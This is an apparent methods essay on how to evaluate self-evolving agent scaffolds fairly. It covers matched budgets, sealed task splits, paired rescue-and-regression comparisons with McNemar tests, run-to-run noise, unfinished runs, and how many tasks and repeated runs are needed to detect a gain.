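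Parallel sampling also makes five attempts at every new task. The budgets in this experiment match only because each task comes up once. Harness evolution made 445 attempts during its search (5 × 89) and then needs only one per new task. For N new tasks, evolution needs 445 + N attempts and parallel sampling needs 5N, so evolution needs fewer beyond about 111 tasks. This count leaves out writing the edits, which Wang and colleagues did not include because they considered it small. The saving matters only if the evolved scaffold beats the seed on tasks outside the search.

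### A null result on 34 tasks

To test that, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 search tasks, 10 gate tasks and 34 sealed tasks, and ran harness evolution again with the tests available.

| | Seed | Evolved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

They conclude that harness evolution "yields no significant gains" and has a strong tendency to overfit. The first statement is correct, but it doesn't show that there was no gain. Two runs on 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so each of the two changes amounts to about one attempt. If two passes of the same scaffold disagree on 12% to 19% of tasks, as they did in the RSIHub experiments, random variation between runs alone gives each change a 95% margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, and the average over the three models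 a margin of 5 or 6. The data are compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss on these tasks. Ruling out a gain of 5 points would take many more tasks or runs.

Wang and colleagues describe a "sharp contrast" with the improvements on tasks that the search had used, but those improvements were also small, averaging 2.1 points in single attempts. Even if the full gain had carried over, this test probably would not have detected it. AHE's sealed result in RSIHub, on the closely related Terminal Bench 2, was more favourable, but it came from only 20 tasks and one pass of the seed, so neither result is conclusive.

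Wang and colleagues also infer that the edits encode "task-specific shortcuts". But their examples of memorized fixes, such as the exact version of a proof assistant to install for one task, come from harness scaling, which is supposed to adapt to a single task. The edits they describe for harness evolution look more general. Those edits added instructions to copy fragile files before changing them and to recheck the task's constraints before finishing, along with reminders about the remaining turns. Such advice could fail to help because the model already follows it, which wouldn't be overfitting. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the solvable tasks in Terminal-Bench. The sealed scores can't show whether the edits overfit or were redundant.

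### Adapting to one game at a time

The same paper has a much more favourable result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The score compares an agent's action count with a human baseline. Wang and colleagues started from a strong existing scaffold, VISTA, with its memory switched off. One agent kept this scaffold fixed and used sequential refinement, while the other could write its own notes, skills and tools during the game. Over 25 public games, being able to rewrite the scaffold raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

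Their logs show how the tools helped. In one game, the player must match small symbols that may be rotated or reflected. An agent that could write only notes misread the symbols, resorted to trying combinations, and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When the same model was allowed to write code, it wrote a tool to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and won the game in 256 actions.

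The budget was equal only in game actions, with a limit of 2,000 per game. Reasoning and use of the agents' own tools did not count toward the limit, and the agents ran these tools 132 times per game with Claude Opus 4.8 and 197 times with GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect extra computation. A second test, on five games and simulators from EdgeBench, gave both approaches 12 hours, including the time spent editing the scaffold. Harness scaling scored higher in seven of the ten model-game combinations. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

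These are good results for rewriting a scaffold while working on a hard task, but they don't measure transfer. Each game had its own scaffold, which kept changing until the game ended. A tool called "level2_status", written for one puzzle, has no obvious use in another. A transfer test would freeze the scaffold after some of the games, then compare it with the original VISTA scaffold on different games, with the same limits on actions and tokens for both.

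### Larger models, more reasoning, more attempts

Another way to improve results is to keep the scaffold and change the model or its settings, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used as their baseline in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a legal case, an evolved scaffold with the small model GPT-OSS-20B beat the seed scaffold with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points in a single attempt. By 11 attempts the larger model was ahead, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the cases at least once, compared with 56% for the smaller model. The final gap is only four of the 100 test cases, but the loss of a 16-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

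On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the unmodified scaffold with the model at high reasoning effort beat both evolved scaffolds with the same model at medium effort, in single attempts and over 128 attempts. This comparison also had unequal budgets, because the high-effort runs had a time limit three times as long.

Kim and colleagues' verdict on transfer also depended on the number of attempts. They took a scaffold evolved on three text-classification datasets and ran its frozen code on three new ones, giving both it and the seed scaffold labelled examples from the new data. In single attempts, the evolved scaffold was slightly better than the seed on two of the three. With two attempts each, it lost that advantage, and with 64 it was behind on all three, by 6 to 11 points. They found one reason in the evolved scaffold's code. For datasets with many short labels, it used a prompt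 that allowed several answers, which suited the legal cases but not a set of banking queries that each had exactly one correct label. The seed also drew new examples for every attempt, which may have made its answers more varied.

Whether the reversal matters depends on how the scaffold is used. Someone who accepts the first answer needs a high pass@1, while a system that can check many answers benefits more from a scaffold that solves more tasks over many attempts.

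### How much the seed leaves to gain

The size of a gain also depends on the starting agent. A seed agent that can't search a codebase or recover from a failed command has room for improvements that any experienced developer would make and that existing scaffolds already include. Rediscovering them automatically is an achievement for the search method, but it has little value to someone who could install a better scaffold for free.

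*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) provides the figures needed to check this. It tests how well different models improve small, deliberately untuned seed scaffolds. Ten combinations of an editing model and a coding tool each ran two searches per benchmark, and the final scores came from a sealed set of tasks. For context, the paper also reports results for five ready-made scaffolds on the same sealed tasks with the same underlying model. It gives each gain as a share g of the distance between the seed's score s and a perfect score, so the evolved score is s + g(1 − s). The evolved scores below are calculated this way for the combination with the largest gain.

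| | Seed | Best evolved | OpenCode | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 73.4% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.2% | 72.0% | 43.4% | 70.1% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 46.1% | 60.7% | 60.7% (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 46.9% | 50.8% (OpenHands) |

On Terminal-Bench, the best search nearly doubled the seed's score but still finished almost 15 points, or about five of the 36 sealed tasks, behind OpenCode, a mature open-source coding agent. The editing model in this case ran inside OpenCode, so it wrote a worse scaffold than the one it was using. Searches averaged only about 34%. On the two document-research benchmarks, OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the best evolved scaffolds scored slightly higher than every ready-made one. GAIA's seed was a non-working stub, so the GAIA score measures building an agent from scratch.

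These results suggest that search can turn a poor scaffold into a competitive one on some kinds of task. The best evolved scores are slightly inflated, because they come from whichever of several combinations scored highest on the sealed tasks. Ursekar and colleagues also note that they did not systematically vary the strength of the seed, so the differences between benchmarks can't show how much a stronger seed would have reduced the gains.

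Xia and colleagues, who developed TransHarness, explain why a strong seed is harder to improve. Let p₀ be the seed's success rate, r the share of its failures that the new scaffold rescues, and q the share of its successes that become regressions. The gain is then

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q.

An edit that fixes 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes would add 14 points to a seed that solves 24% of tasks and 5 points to one that solves 60%, but it would subtract 2.5 points from one that solves 90%. The gains probably differ even more in practice, because the tasks that a strong scaffold still fails tend to be harder to fix.

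But a mature scaffold does not always score high. Xia and colleagues tested their method with three models on two benchmarks, starting once from a lightweight scaffold and once from the mature scaffold made for each model. The average gain was 3.1 points from the lightweight scaffolds and 4.0 from the mature ones. The largest gain, on the DeepSWE benchmark, raised Qwen Code from 55.8% to 63.7%, but the lightweight Mini-SWE scored 65.5% with the same model and no evolution, so switching to Mini-SWE would have helped more than evolving Qwen Code. A study should therefore report the evolved scaffold alongside both its seed and the best ready-made scaffold, as Srikanth and colleagues did with a human-engineered baseline for their research agents.

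### What to hold fixed

If the scaffold is to explain a difference in scores, the rest of the setup has to stay the same:

- The model, its exact version and its reasoning effort. A scaffold from *SelfSearch* raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 65.2% to 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With more reasoning and looser limits, the same scaffold reached 82.0%, so changing the settings added more than the search had. That score tied with Codex, the best of nine public scaffolds under the same settings, but setting it against the seed's 65.2% would credit the search with both effects.
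- Limits on time, steps and attempts, since a tight limit like SICA's five minutes can inflate the gain.
- Knowledge about the tasks. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem and matched its published result in three runs out of three with the original prompt, which contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them.
- Tokens and cost per task, counting every call that the scaffold makes.

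A comparison between two search methods also needs the same seed, the same number of candidates and the same model writing the edits. In HarnessOpt-Bench, changing that model moved the normalized gain by 0.14 on average, nearly twice the effect of changing the coding tool it used. *HarnessFlow* (2026) follows this design, giving its own method and a rival the same starting scaffold, coding agent and budget of 15 candidates. It also runs production agents as a reference.

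Cost per task is the hardest item to equalize, because the scaffold determines how often the model is called. *VideoEvolve* (2026), which evolves scaffolds for locating events in videos, reports that its final version uses more calls and more input tokens than the seed. *HarnessX* (2026) gained 11.2 points on ALFWorld, also at a higher cost per task. In such cases, the seed should get the same budget per task as the evolved scaffold. If the evolved scaffold costs twice as much, a fair baseline is the seed with two attempts and the model choosing between them, or with enough extra reasoning to double its cost.

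The cost of the search belongs in a separate column, since users pay it once. *MESH-Harness* (2026) reports $166.61 for searching and testing on four sets of tasks. Testing the selected scaffolds accounted for only $1.98 of that. The search is worth its cost only if people use the result often enough. SelfSearch's search with DeepSeek cost $4.03. One of the two resulting scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench Multilingual from 68.3% to 73.3% and cut the average cost per task from 5.2 to 3.3 cents. At that saving, the search pays for itself after about 210 tasks, without counting the higher success rate.

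## Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks

Once the seed and evolved scaffolds have run on the same sealed tasks with the same budget, researchers can compare their outcomes task by task. This paired comparison is a better way to judge whether chance could explain the gap in scores than comparing the two totals. Both scaffolds use the same model, so they tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. Tasks with the same outcome contribute nothing to the gap, so the paired comparison focuses on those where the outcomes differ.

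### The two-by-two table

In an invented example with 89 tasks (the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1) and one run per task, the seed scaffold solves 62 tasks and the evolved scaffold solves 68.

| | Evolved solves | Evolved fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed solves | 56 | 6 (regressions) | 62 |
| Seed fails | 12 (rescues) | 15 | 27 |
| Total | 68 | 21 | 89 |

Each task gets a difference of +1 for a rescue, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise. With b rescues and c regressions among n tasks, the mean difference is (b − c)/n, here 6/89 or +6.7 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

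SE = √( [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n ),

which comes to 4.7 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +16.0 points.

With only the two totals, we would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of tasks. The standard error would then be √( [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n ), or 6.6 points, where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates. Pairing, which only requires keeping the outcome of every task, removes the variation that both scaffolds share because some tasks are harder than others. The correlation between the two sets of outcomes is about 0.5 in this example, so pairing halves the variance, and an unpaired study would need about twice as many tasks for the same precision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same gain in precision with matched differences between two systems.

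McNemar's exact test asks how surprising the split between rescues and regressions is. If the two scaffolds had the same chance of solving each task, a task on which they differ would be as likely to be a rescue as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The example has 18 such tasks. The probability of 12 or more heads in 18 tosses is

[C(18,12) + C(18,13) + … + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 31,180 / 262,144 = 0.119.

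Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.24. Two equally good scaffolds would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a gain. It also isn't evidence that the gain is zero, because the interval extends to 16 points.

The p-value depends on the numbers of rescues and regressions, not just the totals. Six rescues and no regressions would also raise the total from 62 to 68, but the standard error would fall to 2.7 points and p to 0.03. With six regressions, the evolved scaffold would need 17 rescues, a net gain of 12.4 points, for p to fall below 0.05. Readers can run the test themselves if a paper reports both counts.

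### Why a strong seed tolerates few regressions

In the formula for the gain, (1 − p₀)r − p₀q, the first term is the share of all tasks that are rescues and the second the share that are regressions. In the example, the evolved scaffold rescues 12 of the seed's 27 failures, so r is 44%, and loses 6 of its 62 successes, so q is 9.7%. The gain is positive only if

q < r(1 − p₀)/p₀.

If a seed scaffold solves half of the tasks, an edit that fixes 20% of its failures raises the overall score only if it breaks fewer than 20% of its successes. That limit is 6.7% for a seed that solves 75% of the tasks and 2.2% for one that solves 90%.

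Xia and colleagues compared TransHarness with three other ways of evolving a scaffold, and regressions decided the ranking. They chose 100 source tasks, mostly hard ones, from the 731 software tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In public records, models had solved these 100 tasks 7.2% of the time on average and had never solved 78 of them. The seed scaffold attempted each task three times, producing 300 recorded attempts.

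TransHarness looks for tasks that the seed sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A language model compares a success with a failure on the same task and writes a rule consisting of a trigger and guidance on what the agent should check when the trigger fires. One early rule was to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. A reviewing model narrowed this to failures caused by the agent's own change, because a sound attempt had left an unrelated failure unfixed. The system then replays each rule on recorded attempts at other tasks and discards rules that fire on almost every attempt or fire more often on successful attempts than on failed ones. Another check removes rules that depend on the solution to the source task. Xia and colleagues also break a gain down into how often a rule fires and how much it helps when it does.

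They then froze the scaffolds and tested them on DeepSWE v1.1, whose 113 tasks come from none of the source repositories. All four methods started from the same lightweight seed, Mini-SWE, with the same model and the same recorded attempts. Three runs per task make 339 attempts for each scaffold, of which the seed solved 248, or 73.2%. The paper gives rescues and regressions as percentages of all 339 attempts, and they convert to these counts:

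| | Rescues | Regressions | Net change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 43 (12.7%) | 57 (16.8%) | −14 (−4.1 points) | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 45 (13.3%) | 44 (13.0%) | +1 (+0.3) | 73.5% |
| RRSI | 39 (11.5%) | 38 (11.2%) | +1 (+0.3) | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 44 (13.0%) | 33 (9.7%) | +11 (+3.2) | 76.4% |

The two scaffolds rescued similar numbers of tasks, but Meta-Harness had 57 regressions and TransHarness had 33. Because the seed scored 73.2%, a scaffold matches the seed's score when its rescue rate is 2.7 times its regression rate. TransHarness rescued 48% of the seed's failures and lost 13% of its successes, a ratio of 3.6. Meta-Harness rescued 47% and lost 23%, a ratio of about 2.

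The table is better evidence about the four particular scaffolds than about the rival methods. Search budgets were unequal, and Meta-Harness tried only one candidate. RRSI tried four candidates on ten tasks each and rejected all of them, so Xia and colleagues tested the rejected candidate with the best source score.

### Two copies of the same scaffold

Xia and colleagues interpret the low number of regressions as a sign that TransHarness disrupts fewer successful attempts. But rerunning the unchanged seed would also have produced some apparent rescues and regressions. In the RSIHub experiments, two runs of an unchanged agent had different outcomes on 12% to 19% of tasks. On average, half of such differences look like rescues and half like regressions.

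Setting the model's temperature to 0, which should make it always choose the most likely next token, does not remove this variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), on agents that build web applications, contains an unplanned test of this. In one of its two conditions, a simulated user gave feedback after a failed first attempt, so the setup for first attempts was identical in both. First-attempt outcomes still differed on 113 of 980 tasks with one coding model and on 104 of 820 with another. On one project with the second model, the success rate was 60% in one condition and 25% in the other.

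Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

Two other studies report how many tasks had mixed results over several identical runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests agents on diagnosing system faults, 30% to 36% of cases had mixed results over three runs with the weaker model. In each of these cases, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs disagreed on average on 20% to 24% of all cases. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged scaffold four times on 104 database tasks, and 45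 of the tasks had mixed results. For each of those 45, three or four of the six possible pairs disagree, so two runs disagreed on average on 22% to 29% of all tasks.

| | Identical passes | Tasks on which two passes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| *WatchPoint*, web development | 2 for each of two models | 11.5% and 12.7% |
| *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, fault diagnosis | 3 | 20–24% |
| Chen and colleagues, database tasks | 4 | 22–29% |

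At these rates, two copies of the same scaffold would get different results on 10 to 26 of 89 tasks. The invented example has 18 such differences, which is within that range, so the 12 tasks that only the new scaffold solved can't be counted as 12 problems it fixed. It may have fixed some of them, but the seed scaffold might solve several on a second try.

The same caution applies to the TransHarness counts. TransHarness and RRSI each disagreed with the seed on 77 of the 339 paired attempts, or 23%. If two copies of the seed disagreed that often, chance alone would produce 38 or 39 regressions, more than the 33 that TransHarness had. Xia and colleagues ran the seed three times, so they could measure how often its runs disagree, but they do not report this.

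McNemar's test already allows for random changes that balance out, but it treats the tasks as independent. An overloaded server or a new version of a hosted model can affect a whole pass at once. A same-against-same control is therefore still necessary, and it also helps interpret the counts. Chen and colleagues' four identical passes solved 60, 54, 58 and 48 of the 104 tasks. If the first pass had been the evolved scaffold's and the last the seed's, the comparison would have shown a gain of 11.5 percentage points.

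Running the two scaffolds at the same time and on the same machines reduces this risk. In the main experiment of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had every machine run every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not disadvantage just one combination. They also warn that the provider of a hosted model can change its software or server load at any time. Such changes can affect the comparison when a study takes the seed's score from an old leaderboard.

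### Several runs per task

Repeated runs reduce the noise from individual attempts, but they do not create new tasks. Three runs on each of 113 tasks yield 339 outcomes, and outcomes on the same task tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case of an agent that always gives the same answer, the second and third runs would add nothing, yet a formula that treated all 339 as independent would shrink the standard error by a factor of 1.7. The analysis should therefore keep each task's runs together:

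1. For every task, average the seed's runs and the evolved scaffold's runs separately, then subtract. A task that the seed solved once in three runs and the evolved scaffold twice has a difference of +0.33. Partial credit works the same way.
2. Average the differences over all tasks to get the gain.
3. For an interval, draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Each task brings along all its runs with both scaffolds. Recompute the gain, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is a task-level bootstrap.
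4. For a p-value, toss a coin for every task and swap the labels "seed" and "evolved" on all its runs if it lands heads. Recompute the gain and repeat. The p-value is the share of relabelled gains that are at least as far from zero as the real one. This is a permutation test.

With one run per task, the permutation test is the same as McNemar's exact test. Swapping the two scaffolds' results has no effect on tasks where the outcomes are equal, and each of the other tasks is equally likely to be counted as a rescue or a regression.

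If tasks come in families, such as the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, the bootstrap should resample whole families when the claim is about new repositories. With only 12 repositories the interval will be rough, but resampling single tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

Averaging within tasks also avoids an arbitrary choice of which runs to pair. Suppose the seed solves a task only in run 1 of three, and the evolved scaffold solves it in two runs of three. If the evolved scaffold succeeds in runs 1 and 2, pairing runs by number gives one rescue and no regressions. If it succeeds in runs 2 and 3, there are two rescues and one regression. The net gain is one in both cases. Xia and colleagues paired runs by number, so a different numbering could have changed their 44 rescues and 33 regressions, but not the net change of 11.

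They did use a task-level bootstrap for the gain itself. From 50,000 samples they obtained a 95% interval of −2.4 to +8.8 points around the gain of 3.2, so the 11 extra successes are compatible with no improvement at all. Treating the 339 pairs as independent would have given a slightly narrower interval, from −1.8 to +8.3. The individual passes show the same uncertainty:

| DeepSWE, 113 tasks | Seed solved | TransHarness solved | Gain (points) |
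|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 80 | 87 | +6.2 |
| Pass 2 | 83 | 87 | +3.5 |
| Pass 3 | 85 | 85 | 0.0 |

The first pass showed a gain of 6 points and the third showed none, so running only one pass could have produced either result.

Xia and colleagues also give intervals for three other tests with the same family of models. The largest gain on a full benchmark, 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, has an interval from −1.1 to +12.4, and the other two intervals also include zero. The paper describes all its scores as means of three runs, but all twelve Terminal-Bench scores for its own configurations correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 89. Means of three runs would usually fall between those values, so the scores probably come from single runs.

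One interval excludes zero. On the 16 DeepSWE tasks whose combination of requirements never occurred in the source set, Mini-SWE gained 14.6 points (interval 6.2 to 25.0), or 7 more successes in 48 attempts. On the other 97 tasks, it gained 1.4 points, or 4 more successes in 291 attempts. The interval for the 16 tasks may be too narrow, because a bootstrap resamples only the observed tasks and often understates the uncertainty when there are so few. The result is therefore weak evidence for the surprising conclusion that the rules worked best on the least familiar tasks.

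The best evidence for TransHarness is that all twelve combinations of model, starting scaffold and benchmark improved. The combinations share two sets of target tasks, so they are not independent experiments, but each has its own runs of the seed and the evolved scaffold. Although most of the individual gains are within the noise, twelve positive differences would be unlikely if the rules had no effect.

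The claim that Meta-Harness got worse on new tasks is less certain. Xia and colleagues give no intervals for the rival methods, and even if all 339 pairs were independent, the interval around Meta-Harness's 4.1-point loss would run from −9.9 to +1.6. They found a clearer loss when they changed TransHarness's rules to prescribe a particular correction instead of having the agent reassess the evidence. This version had 30 rescues and 56 regressions against the seed, and the score fell to 65.5%. The same rough calculation gives an interval from −13.0 to −2.4 points, far enough from zero that dependence between runs probably would not change the conclusion.

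### Five paired tests in one case study

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) publishes the counts behind each of five search runs. The agent answered questions from LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The search mostly rewrote the instructions for the model that reads the retrieved messages. Each run used 50 questions to find edits and 100 others to decide which edits to keep. The table compares the agent's starting and final versions on those 100 questions.

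| Split | Rescues | Regressions | Gain (points) | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1 | +10 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 8 | 2 | +6 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 7 | 2 | +5 | 0.180 |
| 101 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.000 |

On split 7, both versions got the same 72 questions right and the same 16 wrong, so the test used only the 12 questions on which they differed. A bootstrap over the questions gave an interval of +2 to +15 points for the difference in accuracy. Split 11 had nearly the same ratio of rescues to regressions, but with two fewer rescues the p-value rose above 0.1.

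Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one gives a small p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and only split 5 has a p-value below the resulting 0.01. But the 100 questions were a gate set. The search on split 5 accepted four edits in a row after checking each one on these questions, so its p-value of 0.006 is too low. Nakajima acknowledges this and proposes a third set of questions that neither the search nor the gate has used.

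Split 101 shows what can happen when a gate doesn't account for noise. An edit passed if it did not lower the score on the 100 questions, and six edits passed. Nakajima compared the pipeline with and without each new edit. One of the middle edits gained 9 points, but the last gained only one, with 7 rescues and 6 regressions. The final version scored only one point higher than the starting version. Nakajima reports the final version rather than the best intermediate one, because choosing the highest-scoring version would have been selection on the outcome.

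Adding up the five splits gives 43 rescues and 13 regressions, with p below 0.0001. This p-value is hard to interpret because the splits all come from the same 500 questions, and some questions appear in several splits. Nakajima treats it as descriptive and gives more weight to the change being positive in all five splits. That is reasonable evidence that the edits helped on this benchmark, but the gate favoured edits with a positive change, so some of the consistency comes from the procedure.

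Individual regressions can suggest what went wrong. One question on split 7 asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes. The new instructions included a rule to trust the latest value for questions about changing facts. Nakajima blames this rule for the wrong answer, since the question required counting. The explanation is plausible, but each version was run only once, so the failure could also have been due to chance. The records of two earlier searches contain only the overall changes, +4 and +3 points, so nobody can now examine their individual regressions or run a paired test.

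### Runs that never finish

Some runs end without an answer because the agent crashes, exceeds its time limit or fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). Counting these runs as failures instead of dropping their tasks can reverse the ranking of the two scaffolds.

Chen and colleagues compared their method, Belief-Calibrated Optimization (BCO), with an otherwise identical search. In BCO, the model that edits the scaffold also keeps a document of its beliefs about what each edit will do. It predicts each edit's effect before the test and corrects the document afterwards. The other search had no such document. They evolved scaffolds for the simulated apps of AppWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then ran the frozen scaffolds with another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 372 held-out tasks.

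BCO's scaffold sent all the agent's notes back to the model at every step, with no limit on their length. This worked with the original model because its notes were short. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote longer notes, which overflowed the context window. As a result, the scaffold returned nothing on 65 to 99 tasks, depending on the model's reasoning effort. The other scaffolds finished every task.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks counted | Seed | Search without the document | BCO |
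|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | All 372 | 55.6% | 68.5% | 51.6% |
| High | 273 finished by all | 59.0% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Medium | All 372 | 50.0% | 60.8% | 52.4% |
| Medium | 295 finished by all | 54.6% | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Low | All 372 | 43.8% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Low | 307 finished by all | 48.9% | 55.4% | 64.5% |

At high effort, excluding the 99 tasks that BCO's scaffold could not finish moves BCO from last place to first. BCO solved 192 tasks in both rows, but the denominator fell from 372 to 273. The scaffold from the other search solved 255 of all 372 tasks but only 190 of the 273, so the exclusion removed 65 of its solved tasks and none of BCO's.

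The full set gives the right answer for someone choosing between the two scaffolds, because an agent that returns nothing has failed. The smaller set shows how good BCO's strategy would be if its notes fitted into the context window. Even then, the comparison is biased towards BCO, because it includes only tasks where BCO's own run finished, and runs that are going badly tend to get longer. Chen and colleagues report both results and note that transfer to the new model also depends on how much context a scaffold uses.

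The same reasoning applies to timeouts. If a scaffold takes so many steps that it exceeds a shared limit, that is a property of the scaffold. An outage at the model's provider is not, so rerunning the task is fair as long as the same rule applies to both scaffolds and nobody chooses which tasks to rerun after seeing the scores. Xia and colleagues followed this approach on DeepSWE, counting crashes, agent errors and exhausted budgets as failures and replacing only runs that the infrastructure had interrupted. When the cause is unclear, for example when a slow server pushes a long run over its time limit, a study can report the result both ways.

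Excluding tasks based on the seed's earlier results causes a related bias. Suppose a study tests the evolved scaffold only on tasks that the seed failed twice. A task that the seed solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of being included, and the unchanged seed would still have a 30% chance of solving it on a third run. Any scaffold would seem to fix some of these failures, and none could show a regression. To measure the gain on such a set, the experimenter has to rerun the seed on the selected tasks and use only the new runs as the baseline.

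## How many tasks and repeated runs are needed

With three runs of each scaffold on 113 tasks, the interval for the TransHarness gain on DeepSWE was −2.4 to +8.8 points. More runs of the same tasks can narrow it by averaging out the agent's randomness, but only adding tasks can reduce the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

### Two sources of noise

The true gain on a task is the difference between the two scaffolds' probabilities of solving it. An edit may help a lot on some tasks and hurt performance on others, so another sample of similar tasks would have a different average gain, even without measurement error. T is the variance of the true gains across tasks.

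The experimenter also has to estimate each probability from a few runs. One run of a task that the seed solves with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and S₀ is the average of this over tasks. S₁ is the same average for the evolved scaffold. Averaging k independent runs divides both by k, and averaging over n tasks divides everything by n:

Var(gain) = [T + (S₀ + S₁)/k] / n.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for comparing two language models, and it applies equally to two scaffolds. The formula has no term for differences in task difficulty that affect both scaffolds equally, because pairing removes them.

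Take 89 tasks with T = 0.02 and S₀ = S₁ = 0.10. The true gains then have a standard deviation of 14 points, and two runs of the same scaffold disagree on 20% of tasks. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs per task | For a claim about similar tasks | For a claim about these 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 0 |

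The last column leaves out T. This is correct when the claim covers only these tasks, for example that the evolved scaffold should rank above the seed on a particular leaderboard. The tasks are then fixed, and enough runs would determine the gain exactly. A claim of transfer is almost always broader, so T must be included. The task-level bootstrap includes it automatically because it resamples tasks, whereas resampling only the runs within each task leaves it out.

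The values in the example are realistic. In the DeepSWE test, the two scaffolds had different outcomes in 77 of 339 paired attempts, so the variance of a single paired difference was 77/339 − (11/339)² = 0.226, which estimates T + S₀ + S₁. The published interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. Squaring this and multiplying by 113 gives 0.092, which estimates T + (S₀ + S₁)/3. Solving the two equations gives about 0.20 for S₀ + S₁ and about 0.025 for T. These estimates are close to the values in the table, although one experiment can't determine them precisely.

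With at least two runs per task, experimenters can estimate the variances directly. If a scaffold solves a task c times in k runs, c(k − c)/[k(k − 1)] is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), and averaging it over tasks gives S₀ or S₁. The variance of the observed differences between scaffolds overstates T because it also includes run noise, so they must subtract (S₀ + S₁)/k from it.

### Tasks needed to detect a gain

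Before running a test, we can calculate the smallest gain that it would probably detect. The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real gain of size Δ. To meet it, the standard error must be at most Δ/2.80, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the normal quantiles for the two error rates. The required number of tasks is therefore

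n = 7.85 × [T + (S₀ + S₁)/k] / Δ².

With one run per task and a pass-or-fail grade, the bracket is simply the variance of a paired difference, d − Δ², where d is the share of tasks on which the two outcomes differ. If 20% of tasks change outcome, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 tasks. Other cases work out as follows:

| Gain to detect | 15% of tasks change | 20% change | 30% change |
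|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 620 | 930 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Even the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are too few for a single pass of each scaffold to detect a 5-point gain reliably at the 20% rate. Repeated runs can make up for missing tasks, but they cost more attempts. If T accounts for 0.02 of the variance in the 620-task example, these designs have the same power:

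| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Attempts per scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 620 |
| 3 | 249 | 747 |
| 5 | 175 | 875 |
| 10 | 119 | 1,190 |
| No limit | 63 | – |

With fewer than 63 tasks, no number of runs would be enough. The DeepSWE test also has too few tasks to detect a smaller gain of 3.2 points. Detecting that gain with 80% power would require a standard error of 1.1 points, but with T at 0.025, the standard error on 113 tasks can't fall below 1.5 points, however many runs are done.

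For a fixed number of attempts, it is therefore best to use every available task before repeating any. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one agent makes 400 attempts, and running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. They assume that variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, a higher ratio than any they measured. The benefit is also smaller in a paired comparison, where shared task difficulty cancels out. With the values from the 89-task example, the standard error falls by 47%.

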